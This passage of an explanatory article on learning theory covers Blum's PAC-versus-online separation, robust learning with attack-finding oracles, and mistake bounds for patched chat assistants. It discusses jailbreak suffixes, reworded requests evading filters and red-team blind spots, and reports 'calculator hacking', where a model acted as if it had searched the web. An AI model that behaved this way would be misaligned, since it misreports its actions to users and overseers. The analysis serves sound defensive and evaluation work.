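Blum started from a tree that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had designed. The seed s is at the root. Applying G to it gives 2k bits, and the left and right halves become the two strings on the next level. Each half has k bits, so it can also serve as a seed. After k levels, the bottom row contains 2ᵏ strings, called leaves. The binary digits of a number i specify the path from the root to leaf i, with 0 for left and 1 for right.

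Each seed defines one rule, which labels i with the last bit of leaf i. If the examples contained only the number i, the labels would look like coin tosses to anyone without the seed, so no fast learner of either kind could predict them. Blum therefore added hints to the examples. Wherever the path to leaf i turns left, the example includes the string on the right-hand branch, while right turns add nothing.

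An input that consists of i and the correct hints gets the last bit of leaf i as its label. Every other input gets the label 0.

With k = 100, an example has at most 100 + 100 × 100 = 10,100 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ seeds and therefore at most 2¹⁰⁰ rules, so Halving would make at most 100 mistakes, but it would take those 40,000 years.

### Example 5 in a tree with 16 leaves

Blum illustrates the construction with k = 4 and i = 0101, which is 5 in binary. The path to leaf 5 goes left, right, left, right. We name each string in the tree by the directions that lead to it, with 0 for left and 1 for right, so string 011 is reached by going left, right, right. Because the path turns left at the first and third steps, the example contains the number 0101, string 1 and string 011.

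| Leaves | String they grow from | Is it in example 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 00 | no |
| 4 and 5 | 010 | no |
| 6 and 7 | 011 | yes |
| 8 to 15 | 1 | yes |

The label for 7, or 0111, is the last bit of the right half of G's output on string 011. The label for 12, or 1100, comes from starting with string 1 and applying G three times, going right, left and left. The same calculation gives the hints in example 12, which are strings 111 and 1101.

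Leaves 0 to 5 can't be computed quickly from the example. Leaf 5 is computed from string 010, which is the other half of the output that contains string 011. Knowing one half of a pseudorandom string doesn't help predict the other half quickly, and nobody can quickly run G backwards to find the string that produced both. So even the example's own label can't be computed quickly from the example.

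This works for any i and any larger number j. At the first digit where they differ, i has a 0 and j has a 1. The path to i turns left there and the path to j turns right, so example i contains the string from which leaf j is computed. With k = 100, fewer than 100 applications of G then give example j and its label, however far apart i and j are.

Earlier pseudorandom sequences didn't allow such jumps. Without the secret seed, the only known way to move forwards was one step at a time. Such small steps would be useless to a PAC learner, because 300 examples spread evenly over 2¹⁰⁰ leaves are about 2⁹² leaves apart.

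### Why 300 random examples are enough

The threshold learner kept the lowest score that it had seen refused. Blum's PAC learner does much the same:

1. Collect (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) labelled examples, rounded up.
2. If none has the label 1, predict 0 for every input.
3. Otherwise, keep the example with the lowest index i among those labelled 1.
4. For a new input with index j below i, predict 0.
5. For an input with index j above i, compute the true example j and its label. If the input matches the true example, predict that label. If it doesn't, predict 0.
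6. For an input with index i, predict 1 if it matches the stored example and 0 otherwise.

This hypothesis errs only on examples that have the label 1 and an index below i. The proof for thresholds therefore carries over, with the examples labelled 1, in order of index, in place of the scores from the true cut-off upwards. The learner fails only if all m sampled examples miss the lowest-indexed of these, which together have a probability of at least ε, and the chance of that is again at most

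(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm) ≤ δ. ∎

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 300 examples, the same as for thresholds. The number doesn't depend on k, and every step takes polynomial time.

### The same examples in reverse order

Now suppose an adversary sends the examples in descending order, which in the small tree means 15, 14, 13 and so on. Each example lets the learner compute only the higher-numbered ones, whose labels it already knows, so the next label always looks like a coin toss. With k = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ examples, so a fast learner will never reach the end.

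To prove this, suppose some fast learner makes at most P mistakes on every rule, where P is polynomial in n. It then errs on at most a quarter of the first 4P examples. So for at least one index t among them, the learner predicts the label correctly with probability at least 3/4, averaged over all seeds.

A codebreaker who has example t but not its label could use this learner to predict the label. The codebreaker computes all the later examples and their labels, shows them to the learner in descending order, and then shows it example t. The learner's answer is right with probability at least 3/4.

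Next, we replace the two strings just below the root with truly random bits and grow the rest of the tree from them as before. We then do the same for the next pair of strings along the path to leaf t, and continue down to the bottom. After k replacements, leaf t is random and independent of the hints, so the codebreaker is right exactly half the time.

The success rate has fallen by at least 1/4 over k replacements, so at least one of them lowered it by 1/(4k) or more. For k = 100, that is 1/400. The trees before and after that replacement differ only in whether one pair of strings came from G or from coin tosses. Anyone given 2k bits of unknown origin can put them in that position, run the codebreaker and check the answer. A right answer is more likely by at least 1/(4k) if the bits came from G. This is a fast test that distinguishes G from coin tosses, which contradicts the definition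 of a pseudorandom generator. ∎

Because the proof averages over seeds, it shows that any fast online learner fails on nearly all the rules in the class. *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning* (Bun, 2020) extends the result to learners that may keep making mistakes as long as these become rarer. For any fixed η > 0, no fast learner can keep its expected number of mistakes over T rounds below a polynomial in n times T^(1−η).

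Bun also found a fast differentially private PAC learner for the class. Publishing the stored example would expose one person's data, so the private learner picks an index that is roughly the lowest and computes forwards to it from several examples with lower indices. These all lead to the same string, so publishing it reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Alon and colleagues proved that any class with a private learner has a finite mistake bound, but Bun's result shows that a fast private learner doesn't guarantee a fast online learner.

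### Asking about chosen inputs

Blum proved that *membership queries*, in which the learner chooses an input and asks for its label, make no difference here. The answer is always 0 for an input with wrong hints. If the learner asks about an example with a higher index than one it has seen, it could have computed the answer itself.

A useful question would have to contain a complete example with a lower index than any the learner has seen. But from such an example, the learner could compute forwards to the leaf of the last example it received. It would then have found a whole k-bit string that G is supposed to hide, and the same kind of argument turns this into a test that breaks G.

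Queries do help with some other classes. An online learner can quickly learn finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, if it uses membership queries. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no PAC learner can learn them quickly from random examples alone.

### How much depends on the construction

Blum called the class "very non-natural". Every natural class then known to have a fast PAC learner also had a fast online learner, though the online learner was sometimes harder to find. For example, Ronald Rivest found a PAC learner for decision lists, which are chains of rules such as "if the request names a weapon, refuse; otherwise, if it mentions history, allow", and others found online learners for them later. Blum left open whether any natural class would be a good candidate for separating the two models. The theorem rules out a general fast conversion,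 but it isn't evidence that a typical class with a fast PAC learner lacks a fast online one.

The result also holds for an adversary with realistic computing power, since Blum's adversary needs only the seed, a counter and enough time to run G. For some other classes, the number of mistakes an adversary can force depends heavily on its computing power. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) constructed a class on which an unlimited adversary can force at least 2ⁿ/2 mistakes, while an adversary built from s logic gates can force only on the order of s · log s.

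The class starts from a random set of about half of all n-bit inputs. Each rule labels everything outside the set 0 and may assign any labels inside it. An unlimited adversary can go through the whole set and declare every prediction wrong, but a small adversary can find only on the order of s · log s inputs that it can safely label 1, because a random set has no short description. A learner that predicts 0 except on inputs it has already seen labelled 1 errs once on each input the adversary finds.

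The rules in this class can be too complicated for any fast program to evaluate. For rules that are quick to evaluate, Blanc and colleagues proved a similar gap in the rate of mistakes, but their proof assumes that one-way functions exist and relies on a new conjecture about sets whose members are easy to recognize but hard to generate.

### One mistake slowly or many mistakes quickly

Blum asked whether an assumption weaker than the existence of one-way functions could separate the two models. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* uses a weaker assumption to prove instead that a class can have Littlestone dimension 1 even though every fast online learner makes many more mistakes.

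The idea is easiest to see with the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is to find values for n yes-or-no variables that make a given logical formula true. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but trying every possibility takes 2ⁿ steps.

The class has one rule for each formula F, and each input consists of a formula and a position. If the input's formula is F, the label is the bit at that position in an encoded solution to F. Otherwise, the label is 0. The encoding has enough redundancy to recover the solution even if a small fraction of the bits are wrong. If F has several solutions, the rule uses the first in alphabetical order, and if F has none, the rule labels every input 0.

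A learner with unlimited time predicts 0 until it makes a mistake. From that mistake it learns which formula is F. It then tries all 2ⁿ possibilities, finds the solution and makes no more mistakes, so the Littlestone dimension is 1. A fast learner can memorize the inputs labelled 1, but it may make a number of mistakes proportional to n.

The theorem is that, if RP ≠ NP, no learner with polynomial time per round can limit its mistakes to the order of log n. The assumption that RP ≠ NP means that even fast algorithms that toss coins can't solve every problem in NP. It is true if one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved the converse.

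The proof uses Littlestone's conversion. Suppose a fast learner did make only on the order of log n mistakes. The conversion would turn it into a fast PAC learner that needs only on the order of log n random examples for a fixed error rate. To solve a formula F, one could then proceed as follows:

1. Draw that many random positions in the encoded solution.
2. Try every possible combination of bits at those positions. There are only polynomially many combinations, because 2 raised to a multiple of log n is a power of n.
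3. For each combination, run the PAC learner on the resulting examples and use its hypothesis to predict the whole encoded solution.
4. Correct the errors with the code, and check whether the result makes F true.

One of the combinations is right, and with that one the learner probably predicts enough bits for the code to recover the solution. Wrong combinations do no harm because of the final check. This would be a fast randomized algorithm for SAT, and since every problem in NP can be quickly translated into SAT, it would contradict RP ≠ NP. ∎

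The class still has a fast online learner with a polynomial mistake bound, so it doesn't separate the two models. But it shows that the Littlestone dimension can be a poor guide to what a practical learner can achieve. The dimension is 1 for every n, while the number of mistakes a fast learner must allow for grows without limit as n grows.

A sharper version of the trade-off put the number of random examples that a fast learner needs at a fixed fraction of n. It assumed the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which says that any algorithm for a standard form of SAT, even one that tosses coins, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, and independent researchers began examining the work, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption*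 (2026). If the disproof holds, the randomized version is false too, since an algorithm can ignore its coin tosses. The result about log n mistakes would still stand, because an algorithm can be faster than 2^(cn) for every c and still take more than polynomial time.

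## Correcting a classifier with a perfect attack finder

In the conversions so far, the learner found its mistakes on random inputs. Developers who patch an AI model get many of their corrections from red teams, which are people or programs that search for failures. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) analyses a similar process formally. A program searches for alterations to random inputs that make the classifier err, and a learner with a mistake bound uses the altered inputs it finds as corrections.

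### Robust error

Let Z(x) be the set of permitted alterations of an input x, including x itself. For the chatbot filter, it might contain every rewording of a request that keeps its meaning. The *robust error* of a hypothesis h is the chance that a random input has some permitted alteration on which h errs:

robust error of h = Pr[h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in Z(x)],

where x is the random input and y is its correct label. An alteration never changes the correct label.

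Robust error can be far higher than ordinary error. Suppose translation is a permitted alteration, and one of the filter's ten features is that a request is in French, which is harmless. A filter that still has this feature on its list, but is otherwise right, errs only on harmless requests in French. If those make up 0.1% of all requests, its ordinary error is 0.1%. But any harmless request can be translated into French, so if 90% of requests are harmless, its robust error is 90%.

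Realizability also becomes a stronger assumption, because some rule in the class must now be right on every permitted alteration. If users can disguise a weapon's name so well that the request shows none of the ten features, then every list allows the request, so the problem is not realizable.

### The mistake oracle and the conversion

A *mistake oracle* takes a classifier and a labelled input, and either returns a permitted alteration of the input on which the classifier errs or confirms that none exists. It resembles the teacher in an equivalence query, except that it checks only one input and its alterations. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) uses a similar check, called a local equivalence query, and also derives a limit on the number of queries from a mistake bound.

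The conversion is the survival test, using the oracle to check the current filter on each random request. If the oracle finds no failure, the request counts as a correct answer. If it returns an altered request that the filter gets wrong, the conservative learner updates on that altered request with the original's label, and the count of correct answers restarts from zero.

Montasser and colleagues proved that, if some rule in the class has zero robust error, this procedure outputs a hypothesis with robust error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It needs at most

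2(M/ε) · ln(M/δ)

random examples, and no more than that many calls to the oracle or to the learner.

The true rule labels every returned alteration correctly, so the corrections form a legal sequence for the online learner. There are therefore at most M of them, even though the oracle chose each one to defeat the current filter. The rest of the proof is the same as for the survival test, with robust error in place of ordinary error. ∎

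As before, M appears as a factor because each mistake can restart the test, and inside the logarithm because each bad filter might pass by luck. The number of permitted alterations doesn't appear, and the learner never needs a list of them.

The paper's example is a class with the same form as the lists of forbidden features, and M equals the number of features. For ten features and the usual ε and δ, the theorem gives 10,597 requests, while the direct count is still 5,830.

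Cycling also works with the oracle. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) showed in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* that the bound for stable compression schemes also holds for robust error, so the filter again needs 3,392 requests. But eleven passes through them would take 37,312 oracle calls, compared with at most 5,830 for the survival test. Each call is a search for an attack, which may take far more computation than a prediction, so cycling could take more computation overall even though it needs fewer requests. Cycling also requires the oracle to return the same alteration whenever it gets the same filter and request. Otherwise, removing requests that caused no mistakes could still change the final filter.

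### Every alteration, but an average over requests

Robust error of at most 1% means that, for at least 99% of random requests, no permitted alteration defeats the filter. This holds even if attackers have studied the released filter and have unlimited time, because the oracle checked all permitted alterations.

The remaining 1% has no such protection. An attacker can choose which request to start from, and someone who wants instructions for building a weapon will start from a request for them. If such requests make up 0.5% of the traffic, a filter could fail on some alteration of each one and still meet the guarantee. The learner that starts with all ten features on its list avoids this failure because it never wrongly allows a request, but other learners with the same mistake bound may not.

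*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) removes the average by letting the adversary choose the original requests too. The learner sees an altered request, predicts its label, and then finds out the original request and the correct label. The best possible mistake bound is a variant of the Littlestone dimension in which each branching point of the mistake tree holds two original requests that permitted alterations can make identical.

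Knowing which alterations are possible can lower the bound. If any request can be translated into or out of French, the learner can conclude from one harmless request that French isn't on the true list, even if the filter handled that request correctly. The best mistake bound for the 1,024 lists then falls from ten to nine. If the learner knows only that the true set of alterations is one of several candidates, Ashkezari's bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

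### A learner that merely fits its data

The oracle is much less useful to a learner without a mistake bound. Montasser and colleagues (2020) gave an example of a learner that fits all its data and whose rules have VC dimension 1, but the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of alterations.

Suppose the training data consist of one harmless request and one harmful request. Each has 1,000 rewordings, drawn at random from a pool of 2,000. The learner arranges all 2,000 on a line, with the harmless ones first, then allows everything before a cut-off and refuses the rest. Only the learner knows the order. It always chooses the earliest cut-off that fits the examples it has received.

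At first, the classifier refuses all 2,000 rewordings. The oracle returns a harmless one, which in the worst case is the first on the line, so the cut-off moves only one step. Each later correction also moves it one step, for a total of 1,000 corrections. Other ways of combining the learner and the oracle don't help, because each round reveals the label of at most one rewording, and the random split gives no information about the others.

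The learner's choice of cut-off causes the trouble. If it chose the middle of the range still in doubt, it would make at most ten mistakes on the same line. Both learners fit their data, but only the one that chooses the middle limits how often an opponent can correct it.

Developers who can list all the alterations of each training request can instead add those alterations to the training data and run an ordinary PAC learner repeatedly, giving more weight to the cases it gets wrong. Montasser and colleagues showed that the number of runs then grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of alterations.

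### Thresholds again

For a developer who has only the oracle, a finite mistake bound is necessary as well as sufficient. Montasser and colleagues proved this in a 2021 paper, using the thresholds on which online learners failed earlier. Suppose there are only two original requests, one with the lowest possible risk score and one with the highest, and each arrives half the time. A hidden cut-off divides the scores in between into alterations of the first request and alterations of the second.

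The learner can know the distribution of requests exactly and still not know the cut-off. If the class contains k thresholds, the learner may need at least log₂(k − 1)/2 oracle calls to find the cut-off, which is about ten for the million scores used earlier. If the cut-off can be any score from 0 to 1, no fixed number of calls is always enough, even though 300 random examples give an ordinary PAC guarantee.

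When the possible alterations are known, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning, but the learner can't always succeed by picking one rule that handles every alteration of the training requests. For some classes of VC dimension 1, such a rule can fail on a fixed share of new requests, however large the sample. Montasser (2026) solved this in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* by fitting many rules to random resamples of the data and taking a majority vote. Each rule may fail on some alteration of a new request, but the vote fails only if at least half of the rules fail on the same alteration.

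With this method, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, where d is the VC dimension. That matches the best rate for ordinary PAC learning. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proves the same bound using a different resampling method, and extends it to problems where no rule is perfect.

Montasser's method also helps when the developer has only a mistake oracle. The 2021 paper gave a learner whose number of random examples doesn't depend on the Littlestone dimension, but its number of oracle calls could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. With the new method, the number of calls is polynomial in the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension (the VC dimension after inputs and rules swap roles), multiplied by the Littlestone dimension. A larger Littlestone dimension can therefore still require more oracle calls,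 though it need not require more random examples.

### An attack finder that misses some failures

A program can act as a perfect oracle for the filter by checking at most 1,024 combinations of features. An attacker who adds 20 tokens to a language model's prompt, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions. Real attack finders search only a tiny fraction of these, so they may report no failure when there is one.

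An imperfect finder still leads to at most M corrections, since every failure it returns is a real mistake. But the rest of the proof fails, because a filter can now pass the test when the finder misses the filter's failures. A weaker finder may return fewer corrections simply because it misses more failures.

If the finder catches each failure with probability at least q, whatever the filter and the request, then a filter with robust error r is corrected with probability at least qr in each round. The usual test therefore guarantees that r is at most ε/q. With a finder that catches half of the failures, the guarantee is 2% instead of 1%, and doubling the test to 1,060 requests brings it back to 1%.

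Blind spots in the finder are harder to deal with. Suppose the finder rewords requests but never translates them. The filter that wrongly refuses French then fails only on harmless requests that are already in French, which make up 0.1% of all requests. It has about a 59% chance of passing the test of 530 requests, despite its robust error of 90%. A longer test would help only if the designers knew how rarely the finder detects this problem.

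The 2021 paper replaced robust error with the chance that a given finder defeats the classifier on a random input, which can be tested even if the finder is imperfect. The survival test brings that chance below ε using on the order of (M/ε) · log(M/δ) examples and calls to the finder. The finder may be randomized, but it must not change over time, and some rule in the class must withstand it completely. The guarantee doesn't extend to a stronger finder, and the test can't distinguish a classifier that has no failures from one whose failures this finder misses.

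If developers have a perfect finder for each of several kinds of alteration, they can run the finders in turn to get a perfect finder for all of those kinds. But perfect finders for translations and for misspellings might both miss a misspelled translation, unless one of them covers that combination.

Another option is to keep correcting the classifier after release. Montasser and colleagues showed that if the learner receives the correct label after every successful attack and updates before the next one, no attacker can succeed more than M times. This holds for attackers who adapt or use new methods, provided some rule withstands every attack.

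### Weaker finders and larger models

*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) studies teachers who choose counterexamples less adversarially than Angluin's, and allows learning to stop before the learner has found the exact rule. This is closer to how a real team of testers works, since testers rarely find the worst-case counterexample.

For language models, the nearest practical counterpart to the conversion is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks on the current model and train it to handle them. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) examines whether training on weak attacks protects against stronger ones. The attacks are suffixes, strings added to the end of a prompt to make the model comply with a harmful request. According to the paper, training on suffixes of length on the order of √n is enough to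 defend against suffixes of length n. If training on 10-token suffixes were enough to defend against 100-token suffixes, training on 20-token suffixes would be enough to defend against 400-token suffixes.

The paper proves such a bound for linear transformers, a simplified version of the networks behind language models, and its experiments on real models showed a matching trend. Unlike the mistake-oracle theorem, this bound covers attacks that the finder never tried. But it assumes that the new attacks differ from the old ones only in length, and it gives no limit on the number of corrections.

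## What a limit on corrections says about a patched model's failure rate

Adversarial training sets no limit on the number of corrections a language model will need. But suppose someone proves that the developers of a particular chat assistant will never have to make more than M = 200 corrections, whatever people ask it and whichever failures turn up. A failure is a conversation that the assistant handles badly, and each conversation counts as one use.

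Three claims about the assistant's safety sound as if they follow from this limit:

- If the developers notice every failure and correct it at once, the assistant will fail at most 200 times.
- If a red team finds 199 failures, and the developers correct them all and then stop updating the model, it will rarely fail in ordinary use.
- If a version of the model gets through a long test on random conversations without failing, that version will rarely fail in ordinary use.

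The claim about correcting every failure is true, but the one about the red team is false. The claim about the test is true at a given level of confidence, but almost all the evidence for it comes from the test itself.

### Correcting every failure at once

The limit holds for any sequence of conversations, so over T conversations the assistant fails at a rate of at most 200/T. If it handles 100 million conversations a day, its failure rate is at most two in a million over the first day and about one in 180 million over the first year.

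A popular assistant could have that much traffic. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That would be enough for 100 million conversations of 25 messages each. OpenAI has since reported more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

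The limit of 200 covers attackers as well as ordinary users, and it still holds if people start using the assistant for something new. But the failures can come at any time, even 200 in an hour after a year without any.

The limit assumes the developers notice each failure and patch the model before the next conversation starts. With 100 million conversations a day, about 1,160 start every second.

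### Failures that nobody notices

Suppose the developers notice each failure with probability at least q, whatever has happened before. If they miss one, they don't update the model, and it can fail in the same way again.

Let F be the total number of failures. Every failure the developers notice leads to a correction, so they notice at most M. On average they notice at least q · F, which gives

q · E[F] ≤ M, so E[F] ≤ M/q,

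where E[F] is the expected number of failures. If they notice one failure in ten, the expected total is at most 2,000, and if they notice one in a hundred, it is at most 20,000.

The argument works only if the same minimum q applies to every kind of failure. A user may well complain when the assistant refuses a harmless request, but a user who asks for instructions for a weapon and gets them has no reason to complain. If nobody ever reports failures of that kind, q is zero for them and the assistant can repeat them without limit, even if the developers notice 90% of all other failures. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) likewise points out that the usual proof of a mistake bound relies on the learner finding out whether its prediction was correct.

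Developers may also dismiss a genuine report, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes many prompts with a small chance of producing harmful output, including some that the model refused on most attempts. A developer who reruns such a prompt a few times may see nothing wrong.

### Patches that arrive late

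Now suppose the developers notice every failure, but each patch takes effect only after k more conversations. The faulty version stays in service in the meantime and may fail in all of them, so it can fail k + 1 times before the patch replaces it. If the developers correct only the first failure of each version, the corrections still form a legal sequence for the learner, so there are at most M of them. The total is therefore at most

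M(k + 1),

or about Mk when k is large. An attacker can make a version fail this often by finding one prompt that defeats it and repeating that prompt until the patch arrives.

A delay of one second raises the limit from 200 to about 232,000, and a delay of one day raises it to 20 billion, enough for the assistant to fail in every conversation for 200 days. If the developers also miss some failures, each version can fail 1/q times on average before they notice one, and the expected total is at most M(k + 1/q).

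Delay has a similar effect on regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a method by Weinberger and Ordentlich that runs k + 1 copies of a learner in rotation, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. The copies' combined regret can be up to k + 1 times a single copy's regret without the delay.

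Random conversations are much less damaging, because the delay then adds to the number of failures instead of multiplying it. Let hₜ be the version that would handle conversation t if patches were immediate. With the delay, h₁ handles the first k conversations, and after that hₜ₋ₖ handles conversation t. That conversation is as new to hₜ₋ₖ as conversation t − k was, so the chance of a failure is the same. If h₁ has failure rate p, the expected total is at most

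M + kp.

This requires the developers to eventually learn the right answer in every conversation, so that they can go through the conversations in order and find the ones each new version would have got wrong. Mesterharm's *On-Line Learning with Delayed Label Feedback* likewise gives separate techniques for inputs from an adversary and inputs from a fixed distribution.

| What happens after a failure | Limit on total failures |
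|---|---|
| Developers notice it and patch at once | 200 |
| They notice one failure in ten | 2,000 on average |
| They notice one failure in a hundred | 20,000 on average |
| They notice all, and patches take one second | about 232,000 |
| They notice all, and patches take one day | 20 billion |
| The same, but conversations are random and the first version fails once in 10,000 | 10,200 on average |

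### Freezing the model after 199 corrections

If the developers freeze the model, they stop patching it, so it can fail any number of times. After 199 corrections, the model needs at most one more, but the flaw that correction would fix may affect any share of ordinary conversations.

The filter with ten features shows how bad this can be. Suppose all ten features are harmless, so the filter should allow every request. The red team finds nine wrongful refusals, and the developers remove a feature after each one. The tenth feature is that the request is a question, and it stays on the list because the red team phrases its tests as instructions. If 60% of ordinary requests are questions, the filter still wrongly refuses 60% of ordinary requests, although one more correction would fix it.

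One more correction would make the filter perfect, and the assistant would be perfect after its 200th. But the developers may not reach 200, because the proven limit may be higher than the number of corrections this assistant needs. If the red team stops finding failures after 140 corrections, the developers can't tell from the count alone whether there are none left or the testers have run out of ideas.

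In an online discussion about whether such guarantees protect a model when its inputs change, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an online guarantee lapses when training stops. A model that developers train for a while and then deploy could perform arbitrarily badly until they give it corrective data. Christiano also thought it infeasible to use up all the possible mistakes during training, since the developers would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make.

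Some evidence suggests that prompts chosen because they cause failures are a poor guide to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of predicting how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. One method used real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A method that used a random sample of ordinary conversations was right 92% of the time on the same kinds.

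Corrections that come from ordinary use tell the developers more, as software engineers have found with bugs. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, consider a program that starts with N bugs and goes through T random uses, with its developers fixing each bug the first time it causes a failure. A bug that causes failures at rate λ survives all T uses with probability about e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is

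λ · e^(−λT).

Frequent bugs are unlikely to survive, and rare ones do little harm if they do. The worst case is λ = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. Adding up all the bugs gives an expected failure rate of at most

N/(eT).

For 200 bugs and 100 million uses, the bound is about 0.74 in a million. The formula doesn't include the number of bugs fixed so far. T measures only how much random use the program has been through, so 199 corrections from a red team don't increase it. If each bug causes d failures before the developers fix it, the bound becomes Nd/(eT), so ten failures per fix would raise the figure to 7.4 in a million.

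This result limits the average over many possible histories, so a particular program may do worse. It also assumes that fixing one bug leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged. This is doubtful for a neural network, because a single update can change its answers to many unrelated prompts.

### Three million conversations without a failure

A test needs no assumption about how patches work. Suppose the developers freeze a version and then run it on m random conversations from the deployment distribution. If its failure rate is above ε, it gets through all of them with probability below e^(−εm). For ε = one in a million and δ = 5%, that takes

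ln(20)/0.000001 ≈ 3.0 million

conversations without a failure. The limit of 200 corrections plays no part in the calculation. The assistant would have this many conversations in about 43 minutes.

The limit matters if the version fails and the developers want to correct it and try again, as in the survival test. With up to 200 bad versions, each test needs

ln(200/0.05)/0.000001 ≈ 8.3 million

conversations, and testing all 201 versions could take up to 1.7 billion, or almost 17 days of traffic.

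M guarantees that some version will pass, since the version after the 200th correction can't fail at all. It also determines how much longer each test must be to allow for testing many versions. If M were 2,000, each test would grow only to 10.6 million conversations, but the worst-case total would be about 21 billion. The worst case is unlikely because, as Gretta and Price explained, versions that last for millions of conversations tend to pass. If each of the 200 bad versions failed once in 100,000 conversations, finding and correcting their failures would take about 20 million conversations in total.

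Developers who don't know a limit on the number of corrections can again make the tests longer with each version. If the ith test has an allowance of δ/(i(i + 1)), the first test needs 3.7 million conversations and the 200th needs 13.6 million.

Developers need fewer test conversations if the red team goes first. Corrections made before the test don't count as failed attempts, so if the developers test only the final version, the 3.0 million figure applies. But they can't run tests of that length on one version after another and release the first that passes.

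A test that allows no failures often rejects good models. A version that fails once in ten million conversations has a tenth of the maximum allowed failure rate, but has only a 44% chance of completing 8.3 million conversations without a failure.

### Where the random conversations come from

Before release, nobody has had a conversation with the new model. Williams and colleagues therefore took recent conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. Another AI model then checked the new replies for misbehaviour. Across four releases, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Even if all of these had tested a single version and none had contained a failure, we could conclude only that its failure rate was at most 2.3 in a million, at 95% confidence.

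OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments could be expected to measure behaviours no rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the largest error was a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real system, so testing on random conversations isn't enough if the test conditions differ from those in real use. If a certified failure rate of one in a million were too low by the same factor, the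 real rate would be 21 in a million.

Some researchers try to predict rare failures from much smaller samples. Jones and colleagues note that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. Their method estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet, and then extrapolates how the highest of these probabilities will grow as the number of prompts increases. In tests that used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method needs far fewer prompts than a clean test, but it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the sample, so it doesn't provide a guarantee.

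### One in a million at full scale

At 100 million conversations a day, a frozen model with a failure rate of one in a million would still fail 100 times a day, or about 36,500 times a year. To certify a rate below one failure a day, the developers would need about 300 million conversations without a failure, which is three days of traffic.

If they release a tested version and keep correcting every failure as soon as it occurs, they get both the certified rate for that version and the limit of 200 on total failures. The two guarantees depend on different assumptions, so one can hold even if the other doesn't.

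If no model in the class is safe, the problem isn't realizable and the limit no longer holds. The developers may then keep making corrections forever, and perhaps no version will ever pass the test.

If new patches undo earlier ones, and the proof of the limit didn't allow for this, the developers may alternate between correcting the same two failures. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, notes that fixes that introduce new bugs can make a program's failure rate rise and fall in a saw-tooth pattern. A clean test is still valid for the version that passed it, but doesn't cover the version produced by the next patch.

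If inputs change after release, the limit of 200 still holds as long as the corrections continue, but the certificate from the test no longer applies. A kind of conversation that made up 1% of the test but makes up half of actual use can cause failures 50 times as often as it did in the test. Bishop describes a commercial teleswitch (a remotely operated switch) whose reliability dropped suddenly after about five weeks of use, possibly because it had moved from field trials into full operation.

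## Whether language models have a mistake bound

The limit of 200 corrections was an assumption. It is easy to prove that a real language model has some finite limit, but the obvious proof gives a number far too large to use.

Suppose the chatbot filter is a language model with 8 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number. The parameters take up 128 billion bits, so there are at most 2^(128 billion) different filters. If one of them labels every request correctly, halving makes at most 128 billion mistakes. At 100 million requests a day, the filter could mislabel every request for three and a half years without exceeding that limit.

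No computer could run halving on so many rules anyway. Developers usually patch a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. The bound for halving doesn't apply to fine-tuning.

Even the best learner may have a large mistake bound M. If a network can fit every labelling of some set of a million requests, its VC dimension is at least a million, so an adversary can force a million mistakes on any deterministic learner. To prove a smaller limit, developers would need to know something about the true rule that narrows the class of possible rules.

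### Generating text with few mistakes

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, prove much smaller limits by counting possible sets of valid text instead of possible settings of a network. In their model, a *language* is any infinite set of strings, such as all acceptable replies. The generator knows a list of languages that includes the true one. Each round has two steps:

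1. The generator outputs a string that the adversary hasn't shown yet.
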